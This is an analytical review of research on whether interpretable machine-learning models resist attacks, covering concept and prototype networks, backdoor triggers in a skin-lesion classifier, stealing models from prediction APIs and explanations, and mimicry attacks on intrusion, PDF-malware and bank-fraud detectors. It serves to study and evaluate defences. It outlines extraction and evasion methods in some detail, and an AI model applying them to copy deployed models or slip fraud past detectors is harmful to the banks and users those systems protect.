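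In both designs, a large opaque network first detects features such as a curved beak in the image. A person can follow how those features led to the prediction, but not how the network detected them. These models are therefore only partly interpretable, and an attacker who changes pixels is attacking the opaque part.

### Emotions in film music

The music study, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025), used 360 short excerpts from film soundtracks, which experts had rated for eight emotional qualities, including anger, tenderness and tension. The concepts were seven musical properties, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, which musicians had rated for 5,000 snippets.

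The researchers compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary network and a control. The control had the same layers as the concept model, including a bottleneck of seven numbers, but those numbers were not trained to mean anything. If a narrow layer were enough to make a network robust, the control should have been robust too. The researchers also tested the ordinary network and the control after adversarial training on attacked recordings. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and expert ratings without an attack.

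| Network | Layer before the ratings | Adversarial training | Clean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No bottleneck | No | 0.73 |
| Control | Seven unnamed numbers | No | 0.70 |
| Concept bottleneck | Seven named concepts | No | 0.67 |
| Ordinary | No bottleneck | Yes | 0.67 |
| Control | Seven unnamed numbers | Yes | 0.66 |

Hoedt and colleagues trained each network ten times from different random starting points. They then attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, taking up to 1,000 small steps to push its ratings as far as possible from the experts'. Before the attack, every network's ratings were off by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack increased the errors of the two opaque networks most. The errors of the concept model and the adversarially trained networks grew much less, and by similar amounts, but the concept model didn't need the extra computing that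 adversarial training requires.

On clean inputs, the concept model's correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary network and 0.70 for the control. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by about as much. In preliminary experiments, adding adversarial training to the concept model made it even more robust but further reduced its performance on clean inputs.

The control rules out the shape of the network as the explanation, but not the training data. The concept model also trained on the 5,000 rated snippets, while the opaque networks trained only on 288 soundtrack excerpts. More varied data might make any network more robust. A stricter control would be trained to predict seven meaningless targets from the same 5,000 snippets.

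Hoedt and colleagues report a very strong statistical result, t(359) = 13.04 against the ordinary network and t(359) = 12.10 against the control. The number in brackets is the number of paired differences minus one, so the test used 360 pairs, which matches 36 test excerpts times ten runs. The researchers therefore seem to have treated every combination of excerpt and run as independent. But all 36 results in a run come from the same trained network, and all ten runs use the same excerpts. In the extreme case where results within a run moved completely together, there would be only ten independent comparisons, and the t values would shrink by a factor of six, to about 2.2 and 2.0, which would miss the study's threshold for significance. If results moved together by excerpt instead, t would still be about 4. The difference is probably real, because the opaque networks were clearly more fragile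 across the ten runs, but the reported t values overstate how certain it is.

The concept model's lead may also depend on how the study measures error. Expert ratings lie between 0 and 1, but the networks' outputs aren't limited to that range, and under attack they produced numbers far outside it. Anyone using the networks' ratings could cap them at 0 and 1, but the study doesn't report whether the concept model would still lead with capped ratings.

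Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one task. They also used only one attack, which follows the network's gradients. The concept model may have resisted it only because its gradients were hard for the attack to use, as happened with Kouzemtchenko's distilled malware detector. Testing the concept model on recordings built to fool the control would have helped check this.

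### Digits and birds

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on handwritten digits and on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. The digit concepts included curved and straight lines, and the bird concepts were 112 visible traits. The concept models and the standard network had the same layers and differed only in their training. The attacker again had full knowledge.

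On digits, the sequentially trained concept model was the most accurate once the attack was strong enough, beating the standard network by 3.67 points and the jointly trained concept model by 2.15. On birds, the standard network was more accurate without an attack and under the weakest attacks. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.005, the sequential model led it by 10.7 points and the joint model by 9.03.

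Adversarial training reversed the order, putting the standard network slightly ahead on digits and about 9 points ahead on birds. On birds, the standard network also did better against two kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a standard network can adapt more freely because it doesn't have to express everything through a fixed list of concepts. On this evidence, a company willing to pay for adversarial training would choose the standard network, while one that isn't might choose the concept model.

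Adding concepts didn't steadily improve robustness either. On digits, the joint model's accuracy under attack jumped when the researchers added a fourth new concept, then rose and fell as they added more.

### Does a bottleneck have to shrink gradients?

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that concept bottlenecks are less vulnerable. They measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient, the technical name for the network's slopes. For a concept model, the chain rule of calculus splits this into two factors:

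∇h(g(x)) = ∇g(x) · ∇h(c).

The paper then states that the product is smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network, because g discards irrelevant variation and h works on a cleaner summary. But it is an open question whether g does that, and the chain rule does not require either factor to be small. If g(x) = 10x and h(c) = c, the two-step model has a slope of 10, while a direct model f(x) = x has a slope of 1. The paper also describes its standard network as an h applied to a g, with identical layers, so the formula applies equally to both networks.

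A second argument, from information theory, has a similar problem. Rasheed and colleagues measure the irrelevant information that the concepts filter out as H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X). Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains for someone who knows the input X, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the concepts C. But the model computes its concepts from the input, so anyone who knows the input already knows the concepts. The difference is therefore always zero, whether the model is robust or fragile. The experiments may still show a real benefit, but this argument doesn't explain it.

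The argument is sound only if there is a limit on how much the opaque first step can amplify a change in the pixels. Suppose a pixel change of size r can never move the concept scores by more than L × r, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the concept scores must move by at least δ to change the decision, the attacker must change the pixels by at least δ/L, as Sridhar (2026) proves in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*. This bound helps only if L is small, and training a network to recognise named concepts doesn't make L small.

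Sridhar's experiments are less convincing. They cover 15 bird species, include no opaque network for comparison, and test a new training method that is supposed to push decisions further from the point where they flip. The abstract reports that this distance rose from 0.46 to over 4,200, with accuracy falling by at most 2.2 points, but the two figures come from different settings. The distance was 14.3 at the setting where accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%, and accuracy was 61.6% where the distance exceeded 4,200. The larger figure also can't be a real distance. The model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so any two sets of scores are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart, and a model that gives different birds different labels must change its answer somewhere within that distance.

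A prototype network that gives each image the label of its nearest prototype can have a similar guarantee. Let d₁ be the distance from the encoded image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the encoding by r can lengthen d₁ by at most r and shorten d₂ by at most r, so the label can't change while r is below (d₂ − d₁)/2. If the encoding moves at most L times as far as the pixels do, no pixel change smaller than (d₂ − d₁)/(2L) can change the label. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) proposes training the encoder to have such a limit, and describes interpretability as a bonus. The guarantee is a form of stability and would hold even if nobody could interpret the prototypes.

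Without such a limit, prototypes may offer less protection. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) warns that some design choices make prototypes less stable and leave these networks less robust than the best defences against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. It proposes a prototype network built for adversarial settings.

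### Right answer, wrong reasons

As with TreeSHAP's explanations of tree models, an attacker can change a concept model's explanation without changing its decision. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a knee X-ray altered slightly so that the model wrongly detects large bone spurs while its overall severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusted the concept scores might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

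The researchers tested this on 500 images from each of three datasets, excluding images the model already got wrong. One attack was designed to erase concepts the model had correctly detected, without changing its answer. For the X-rays, whose concepts have graded values, they counted any large enough change as a success. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent. The defence in the last two rows trains the model on images altered to disturb its concepts. Hybrid training starts with the concepts alone, then trains everything together.

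| Training method | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, with defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Sequential training produced more robust concepts here, just as it produced more robust answers in the study by Rasheed and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages concepts to pick up accidental clues to the answer. However, when an attack on the X-rays targeted all the concepts at once, the sequential model's concept values moved almost twice as far on average as the joint model's.

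These results show that a readable stage gives attackers a new target, which matters whenever people act on a model's reasons as well as its decision. They don't show that concept models make worse decisions under attack, because an opaque network has no concept scores to falsify.

Prototype explanations have the same weakness. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained three ProtoPNets on bird photos and added noise too faint for people to notice. Before the change, a network matched a stored bird's head to the head in the photo. Afterwards, it matched the stored head to the bird's belly, with a higher similarity score. The species label stayed correct only because the researchers used photos that the network classified correctly both before and after the change. They show examples but don't report how often the attack works.

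Their other experiment involved no attacker. They compressed the training photos of half the bird species into low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely see. The networks learned to use those marks. Similarity scores that were high for a compressed test photo dropped sharply for the uncompressed version, even though the two looked alike. The explanation still highlighted a part of the bird and didn't show that compression mattered.

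### Why studies of concept models disagree

Rasheed and colleagues found that bottlenecks help, while Sinha and colleagues found that they give attackers a new target. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that both can be right because one team measured the final answers and the other measured the concepts.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a concept model built on the same underlying network. They tested both on pictures from an image generator with adjustable settings for named concepts, which let them alter the whole picture slightly or switch individual concepts on and off. When they switched one random concept out of 15 in a bird picture, the ordinary network changed its answer 42.7% of the time and the concept model 45.0%. With five switches, the figures were 77.7% and 80.1%, the only difference on birds that remained statistically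 significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On an easier set of ten object types, both models changed their answers less than 1% of the time.

The difference between the models was clearer under deliberate attacks. The concept model was more robust when the attack adjusted the picture as a whole, but less robust when the attacker could choose which concepts to change.

However, a changed answer isn't always a mistake in this experiment. Switching a bird's wing colour can make the picture show a different species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. The experiment also used only generated pictures, and Zhang and colleagues note that these tests don't replace tests on ordinary pixel changes. The concept models were added to already trained networks, whereas Rasheed and colleagues trained theirs to use concepts from the start.

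Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Li, Srinivas and co-authors as further evidence that a highly interpretable representation can still be fragile. The study examined sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features, with only a few active at once.

### Birds explained by cars

In some demonstrations, the attacker can alter the model itself. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took a prototype network that classifies birds, replaced its stored bird patches with the most similar patches from photos of cars, and retrained the final layer. The best altered version still identified 85.7% of the test birds, compared with 87.2% before, but its explanations matched a bird's eye to a headlight and a black wing to a black car door.

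This works because a prototype is a point in the space of the encoder's outputs. Distances from any large set of fixed points can help locate a new image in that space, much as distances from arbitrary landmarks can locate a town, and the final layer can learn which distances go with which species. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the comparisons make sense. The smallest of the three networks lost more accuracy than the other two, falling from 84.5% to 77.8%.

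Baniecki and Biecek also planted hidden triggers in a different prototype network, PIP-Net, which sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant. A small patch in the corner of an image reversed the diagnosis. They trained one version of the network to keep its explanation much the same when the patch was added, and another to show false evidence for the new diagnosis. With the most vulnerable encoder, the triggers changed 91.0% of predictions in the first version and 97.3% in the second, while accuracy on normal images stayed within 0.1 points of the original.

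This threat differs from evasion because the attacker needs access to the model or its training, which a dishonest supplier might have but a patient or loan applicant normally wouldn't. Baniecki and Biecek didn't plant triggers in ordinary networks, so their results don't show that prototype networks are easier to corrupt than ordinary ones.

The results weaken one argument for interpretable models, that owners can inspect them and find weaknesses before attackers do. An owner who looked through all of PIP-Net's prototypes would see nothing wrong, because none of the images used to illustrate them contains the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottlenecks to be safer because a fixed list of labelled concepts leaves less room for such manipulation, but they didn't test this.

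### Clear gradients in robust networks

The gradient of an image classifier can be drawn as a picture that shows how much each pixel affects the score. The picture looks like random grain for an ordinary network, but tends to show recognisable parts of the object for a network trained to resist attacks. People sometimes cite this difference as further evidence that interpretability and robustness go together.

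Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) note in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that adjusting an image to raise a standard network's score for a chosen class produces a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the image starts to look like the chosen class. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Clear gradients may therefore be common among robust networks, rather than a side effect of one training method.

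A network with clear gradients isn't necessarily robust, because fragile networks might have them too. The simplest example is a linear classifier, whose gradient is its list of weights and is the same for every image. If the weights formed a perfect picture of the digit 3, the gradient would be very clear, but tiny changes to many pixels could still add up to a different answer, as in any linear model with many features.

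Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found some support for the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception. The networks became significantly more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness. However, this training changes the gradients that most attacks follow, so the benefit may come from that change and not from people being able to read the gradients. A network with clear gradients can also have millions of weights that nobody can follow, so a clear gradient is closer to a good post-hoc explanation than to an interpretable model.

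The reason for the link is still uncertain. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, and finds that they affect accuracy and the clarity of gradients differently.

### A readable network that failed, and its repair

Only one network in these studies is simple enough to follow from the pixels to the answer. Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, built it to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. It has about 5,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the encoders in the prototype studies have millions. Its core compares the image with eight pen-stroke shapes, each of which can shift or tilt slightly. A final layer then checks that at least one shape typical of a 3 is present and those typical of a 5 are absent, or the reverse.

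Anyone can see from the eight shapes what the network detects, but without an extra layer in front, its accuracy under attack was zero. The attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 30% of the full range, and the stroke detectors responded in proportion to each change.

Satkiewicz saw this by looking at which shapes the attacked images had matched. Adding a first layer that sorts each pixel into roughly three levels (off, undecided and on) raised accuracy under attack to about 86%. Adding a second layer, which checks whether a pixel lies on a bright line, raised it to about 92%. Without an attack, the finished network was 99.5% accurate.

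This is the best example in these studies of Hall's argument that owners can repair a model they can read. But readability wasn't the only reason the repair worked. Training on noisy images accounted for about 62 points of the final robustness, and developers could put a similar first layer in front of an opaque network. Satkiewicz suggests this but doesn't report a test. The task is also tiny, and a larger version for all ten digits was about 98% accurate without an attack and 80% under one.

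## Tests of whether secrecy protects a model and explanations expose it

Satkiewicz repaired the digit network by looking at which pen-stroke shapes the attacked images had matched. An attacker who could see the same shapes might have used them to plan a better attack. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) say in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that knowing how a model works can help an attacker find its weak points, but can also help its developers find them first.

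People who favour secrecy want to deny attackers knowledge of how a model works. Defenders of openness, including Hall, reply that attackers can work out a hidden model anyway, and that a team that understands its own model can repair it. Researchers have often tested whether attackers can work out a hidden model.

### Copying a model from its answers

In 2016, companies such as Amazon and BigML rented out access to models over the internet. A customer sent a list of features and got back a prediction, usually with a probability. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts on these two services, then copied them using only the answers to their queries.

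Logistic regression was the easiest to copy. With weights w, features x and a constant b, it gives the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker chose x and can calculate the log-odds, the left side of the second equation, from the model's answer. Each exact answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably different queries are enough to find them. For example, if a model with two features has log-odds of −1 when both features are 0, 1 when only the first is raised to 1, and −0.5 when only the second is, the constant must be −1 and the weights 2 and 0.5.

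Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models, and never more than 113. Copying one would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

A service can make copying harder by giving less precise answers. Rounding a probability of 0.2689 to 0.27 changes the log-odds only from −1 to −0.995, but rounding 0.9996 to 1.00 makes them infinite. In tests on logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to find the boundary through repeated queries.

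The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on test data. The first six rows are averages over several datasets, and the last two each cover a single tree.

| Model | What the service returned | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Exact probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels only | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Exact probabilities | 260 | 100% |
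| Logistic regression, several classes | Labels only | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Exact probabilities | 5,410 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Labels only | 108,200 | 99.2% |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves | Label and confidence | 1,150 | 100% |
| Decision tree with 318 leaves | Label and confidence | 29,609 | 100% |

For two-class models, a more exact attack using labels alone took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as the attack using probabilities.

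Secrecy therefore protects a short points score or a small logistic regression least, because an attacker has so little to find out. But a readable model isn't always easy to copy. The larger tree took more queries than the average neural network, even though anyone could follow one of its branches. The attack on trees used each leaf's confidence value to identify the leaf, so rounding the values hampered it on several trees by giving many leaves the same value.

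These counts assume that the attacker can automatically submit any input values. A malware author with a copy of an antivirus product comes close to having that access, but a loan applicant doesn't, because each query may be a formal application that the lender checks against its records. Hall suggests limiting how many rapid predictions one user can get, but a limit loose enough for ordinary customers may not stop an attacker who needs only 41 predictions.

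Secrecy can still offer some protection. Herzog and colleagues' linear detector stopped some disguised malware when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, but none when the attacker had the model. A company that relies on this protection has to assume that nobody can query the model freely.

### From a copy to an attack

An attacker who has a copy of the model can test altered inputs on it in private and submit only the one that works. If the copy is exact, as with the logistic regressions, any input that fools the copy will also fool the original.

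An attacker may need only a rough copy of a model to fool it. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot in which attackers trained a substitute network that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time. Inputs altered to fool the substitute were still highly likely to fool the target. Evading a model is generally easier than copying it, so it takes fewer queries than making a near-perfect copy.

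Attacks don't always carry over between models. Most of Kouzemtchenko's disguised apps also fooled the distilled network, but in Djilani and colleagues' loan tests, records altered to fool XGBoost barely affected the STG network. An attacker who prepares an attack on a substitute model needs one that resembles the target in the ways that matter to the attack. Copying a correctly built monotonic detector doesn't help an attacker who can only add features, because adding features can't lower the detector's score.

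### What explanations add

Some services also return a post-hoc explanation with each answer. For a differentiable model, the simplest kind is the gradient, which lists how steeply the score changes with each feature. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers can use the gradient too, because moving the features against it is the fastest way to lower the score near a given input.

Gradient explanations also reveal the model. The gradient of a linear score w·x is w, so one explanation reveals every weight. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to a network with one hidden layer. The gradient of such a network is constant across a region of inputs and changes abruptly where a hidden unit switches on or off. The difference between the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights, up to a sign that further queries can determine.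 For a network with d input features and h hidden units, the method needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of d, whereas reconstruction from ordinary outputs needs at least on the order of d × h.

Researchers trained copies of image classifiers to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. On handwritten digits, copying a single-layer model took one gradient query instead of 784 queries that returned only outputs. For a convolutional network, reaching 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 output queries. On a harder set of photographs, the same type of network took 100 instead of 10,000, while two much larger networks needed about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without. Smoothing the gradients to make clearer pictures gave almost no protection.

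Explanations saved the largest share of queries on the simplest model, but that model took few queries to copy even without them. They saved 783 queries there, compared with 9,900 on the convolutional network for photographs. Publishing the gradients of a secret opaque model may therefore give up more protection than publishing those of a secret points score.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. An applicant who can fake that income can exploit the explanation without copying the model. Each counterfactual also gives anyone trying to copy the model a point near its decision boundary. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that reproduces decision trees and tree ensembles exactly, using fewer queries than earlier methods. The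 attack requires the service to return the best possible counterfactual, and Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, object that deployed services rarely answer the restricted queries it needs.

The evidence is weaker for SHAP, of which TreeSHAP is one version, and for LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, used both to copy interpretable models hidden behind a query service. Their attack generates new queries by varying the features that the explanation identifies as important. They report using 100 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on a small flower dataset, compared with 644 for the earlier equation-solving method.

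That comparison overstates how many queries explanations save. The 644 queries come from the attack on Amazon's service, where the attackers first had to work out how Amazon divided each feature into bands. Without this step, the flower model has 15 unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues found that one query per unknown was enough. On a dataset of incomes, their method needed 109 queries, while AUTOLYCUS used 1,000 for a 99.8% match. But solving equations requires exact probabilities, which AUTOLYCUS doesn't use, so explanations might still help an attacker when a service returns only labels.

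Magara and colleagues tested which parts of the explanation matter to the AUTOLYCUS attack. LIME ranks the features and also reports the limits of the range in which each value falls, which the attack uses as values to try next. They tested five types of model on six datasets. The table shows the average agreement between the copied model and the original.

| Attack | What it took from the explanations | Agreement |
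|---|---|---|
| Features chosen at random | Nothing | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS without band edges | Ranking | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and band edges | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own band edges | Nothing | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | Nothing | 80.1% |

The ranking added almost nothing on average. The band edges helped by up to 41 percentage points on some datasets, but they aren't secret information about the model. By default, LIME places them at the quartiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges. On a crop dataset, one example of each crop was enough for most of the models. The service's own edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points on average, only when the attacker's data covered fewer than half of the classes.

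CUTPURSE, the researchers' own attack, adds a wider spread of queries and a search for the decision boundary. Its best result on the crop data was a 91.6% match to a logistic regression, using up to 1,000 queries. That model has 7 features and 17 classes, which gives 136 unknowns, and the service returned probabilities, so an attacker should have been able to copy it with far fewer queries by solving equations. The study shows that one family of attacks gained little from explanations that it couldn't get in other ways, and the researchers don't extend the result to neural networks or other types of explanation.

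Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying. They argue that studies should compare the same attacker, with the same data and number of queries, with and without the explanation. Many studies also change the attack, so their results can't show how much the explanation contributed. They did not find that more explanation always means more leakage. Raw gradients cut the queries needed to copy one photo classifier from 20 million to 2.5 million, while two processed versions of the gradient helped less on the same photos.

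Withholding explanations may not help much either, because attackers can sometimes build their own from a model's predictions. Adding noise to explanations doesn't reliably work. In one study in the review, it changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Explanations can also leak details of the person they describe. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's exact SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can therefore calculate the person's data from the SHAP values. The review reports exact recovery for linear regression and approximate recovery on commercial services. Someone who obtained the explanation for an approved customer could learn which details to imitate, though these studies measured data recovery, not impersonation.

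Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) argue in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that an attacker may also alter an input so that the model gives a convincing explanation for a wrong decision, which could mislead a person checking its work.

### Whether defenders find weaknesses first

If attackers can copy a simple model for a few cents, hiding it mostly hinders honest outsiders who might have reported a flaw. But for a readable model to be safer, its owners must also find and fix weaknesses faster than the owners of an opaque model would, by enough to outweigh the help that readability gives attackers.

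Hall's O'Reilly article asserts the first part without testing it. Hall also worries, again without a test, that attackers could come to know an opaque model better than its owners do, but the owners have the advantage of holding the model and its training data.

Satkiewicz's repair supports Hall's view, but nobody attempted the same repair on an opaque model. Other cases count against Hall's view. Fleshman and colleagues found the padding flaw in MalConv, an opaque model, and Chen and colleagues' verifier found violations without anyone reading the rules. Reading the prototypes wouldn't have revealed Baniecki and Biecek's hidden triggers.

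This is thin support for the step the favourable argument depends on. To test that step directly, researchers would plant the same weakness in a readable model and an opaque one of equal accuracy, then give comparable teams the same tools and time to find and repair it. They would record how many teams found the weakness, how long they took, and whether their repairs survived a new attack designed against them. Attackers would need to work on both models too, because a flaw that defenders find in an hour is still dangerous if attackers find it in ten minutes.

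## Impersonation studies

A model computes its answer from the features it receives. If an impostor copies an approved customer's profile exactly, the impostor's features x′ equal the customer's features x, so f(x′) = f(x), whether f is a six-line rule list or a neural network with a billion weights. The model therefore has no weakness for anyone to find by inspecting it. A post-hoc explanation method won't help either, because it would explain both decisions in the same way.

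Monotonicity and stability make impersonation a little easier because the copy doesn't have to be exact. If a bank using a monotonic credit score approves one customer, it must also approve anyone whose entries are at least as favourable on every feature. If the score is stable, a close copy may be enough. Suppose a genuine customer scores 60, the bank approves anyone with at least 50, and no single feature can move the score by more than 10. An impostor who copies all but one feature scores at least 50 and gets the loan.

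This argument limits how much any choice of model can achieve. Let c(x, g) be what it costs an attacker with features x to copy a genuine approved customer g, counting money, time and risk. The cheapest way for the attacker to get approved can never cost more than

min c(x, g), taken over all approved customers g.

A poor model may accept some odd combination of values that costs the attacker less, but no model that approves the same customers can raise the cost above this limit. To raise the limit, the owner has to use features that are harder to copy or check something outside the profile. Chen and colleagues chose some of their monotonic constraints for this reason. In their spam detector, extra followers can make an account look less suspicious but never more, so a spammer who wants that benefit has to pay for an account with many followers.

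### Adding good signs and replacing bad ones

Most impostors copy only part of a profile. Suppose a bank gives a transfer 4 suspicion points if the amount is well above what the customer usually sends, 3 if the customer has never paid the recipient before, and 2 if the transfer comes from an unfamiliar device. It subtracts 1 point for each ordinary payment on the same day and stops any transfer that scores 5 or more. A monotonic version of this score would leave out the subtraction.

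| Transfer | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Large theft from the thief's device | 9, stopped | 9, stopped |
| The same theft among five ordinary payments | 4, allowed | 9, stopped |
| Theft of a usual amount from the customer's own device | 3, allowed | 3, allowed |
| Customer's first payment to a new plumber | 3, allowed | 3, allowed |

The monotonic score stops a thief who adds signs of legitimate activity, but not one who replaces suspicious signs with normal ones. The bank can't block the smaller theft without also blocking the payment to the plumber, because the two have identical features. The detector still helps by limiting the thief to a usual amount.

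### Malware and intrusions that pass as normal

The computer security paper *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) gives the general condition for mimicry. It studies detectors that watch a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when some sequence is in both sets (A ∩ M ≠ ∅).

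The researchers targeted a detector called pH, which learned which runs of six system calls occur in normal use and treated any others as suspicious. An analyst could look up the reason for any alarm, so pH was readable in that sense, although its full list of normal runs was far too long to remember. The researchers took an existing attack on a file server and used software to search for a version that pH would accept, but there was none. They then changed the attack to do similar harm by other means, and the software found a sequence with no suspicious runs, which pH would have missed even at its strictest alarm setting.

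Wagner and Soto checked this sequence against the learned list but never ran the finished attack. They tested only one detector, and although they expected the approach to work against detectors based on neural networks too, they didn't try it. Their study therefore doesn't compare interpretable and black-box detectors under the same attack.

The detector's features were a large part of the problem. pH ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. No model using the same features could have distinguished those two actions. Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors record such details.

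Mimicry also worked against an opaque model in public use. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 trees. They altered 100 malicious files to resemble harmless ones and checked with a separate service that the files were still malicious. All but three had originally scored 100%. After the attack, the median score was 42% when the attackers knew only some of the features, and 28% when they also had the training data and knew the type of model.

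The attackers could change only about a third of PDFrate's features. They could set roughly half of those freely and could only raise the rest. A monotonic constraint could have neutralised changes to the features they could only raise, but not to those they could set freely. Šrndić and Laskov didn't test a monotonic or readable detector.

In testing, a form of adversarial training proposed by PDFrate's designers worked when the real attack matched the one used in training. Otherwise, detection fell below 10%.

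Resistance to mimicry doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. Earlier tests had found Hidost, which detects malicious PDFs, very robust to mimicry. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans used an automated search that altered malicious files without trying to copy any particular harmless file. It got all 500 test files past both Hidost and PDFrate, another detector of malicious PDFs.

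### Fraud shaped to a customer's habits

Bank fraud research is the closest thing to a direct comparison, because researchers ran the same attack on readable and opaque detectors. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) began with one detector, BankSealer, in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*. BankSealer learns each customer's habits and ranks new transfers by how unusual they are. It relies on simple statistics such as histograms, and its designers contrast it with black-box models because analysts can see why it ranks a transfer highly.

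To test BankSealer, which ranks transfers by how suspicious they look, researchers added simulated frauds to about 719,000 transfers by customers of a large Italian bank. When a thief used stolen login details without disguise, BankSealer ranked 90% to 98% of the frauds in the most suspicious 1% of transfers. When the thief shaped the frauds to each customer's habits, that share fell to about 20%.

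The bank's analysts could review between 1% and 5% of transfers. Reviewing the top 5% would still have caught every disguised fraud against customers with enough past transactions. When the test included customers with little history, the top 5% contained only 30% to 43% of the frauds, and analysts would have had to review the top 11% to catch them all.

The paper's introduction gives a more encouraging result, a detection rate of up to 80% with a false positive rate below 10%, but it comes from tests in which the attacker carried out about 10,000 frauds. The reported rates imply that frauds made up roughly a quarter or more of all transfers, and that analysts reviewed about as many transfers as there were frauds, a workload no bank could handle.

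In another experiment, the thief redirected a payment from the customer's own device to another account in Italy, without trying to copy the customer's habits. BankSealer caught 45% of these frauds with a separate profile for each customer, and 18% with one profile for the whole bank. Both versions used the same kinds of statistics, so the difference had little to do with readability. Separate profiles helped because it is harder to match one person's habits than to look like a typical customer.

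That study did not test the disguised frauds on any opaque detector. Carminati, Santini and colleagues later ran a new attack on six detectors in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Logistic regression and BankSealer are the most readable of the six, although the regression used dozens of features. Another of the six, an active learning system, combines a neural network that looks for unusual transfers with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback.

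Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, so all six created the same amount of work for analysts. The attacker had a month of each victim's past transfers and planned thefts of €2,500, €10,000 or €15,000 each. An attacker who didn't know the detector used a substitute trained on older bank data, and carried out only the thefts that the substitute classified as legitimate. The table gives percentages, with ranges across the three amounts.

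| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Disguised frauds missed, detector unknown | Planned frauds still possible, detector known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54 | 98–100 | 97–100 |
| BankSealer | 89 | 75–95 | 22–97 |
| Random forest | 4 | 60–63 | 31–39 |
| Neural network | 13 | 85–89 | 68–78 |
| XGBoost | 6 | 80–87 | 57–73 |
| Active learning | 10 | 54–84 | 28–32 |

An attacker who has the detector never gets caught, because they can test each theft in advance and drop any it would flag. The last column shows how many planned thefts remained after this testing.

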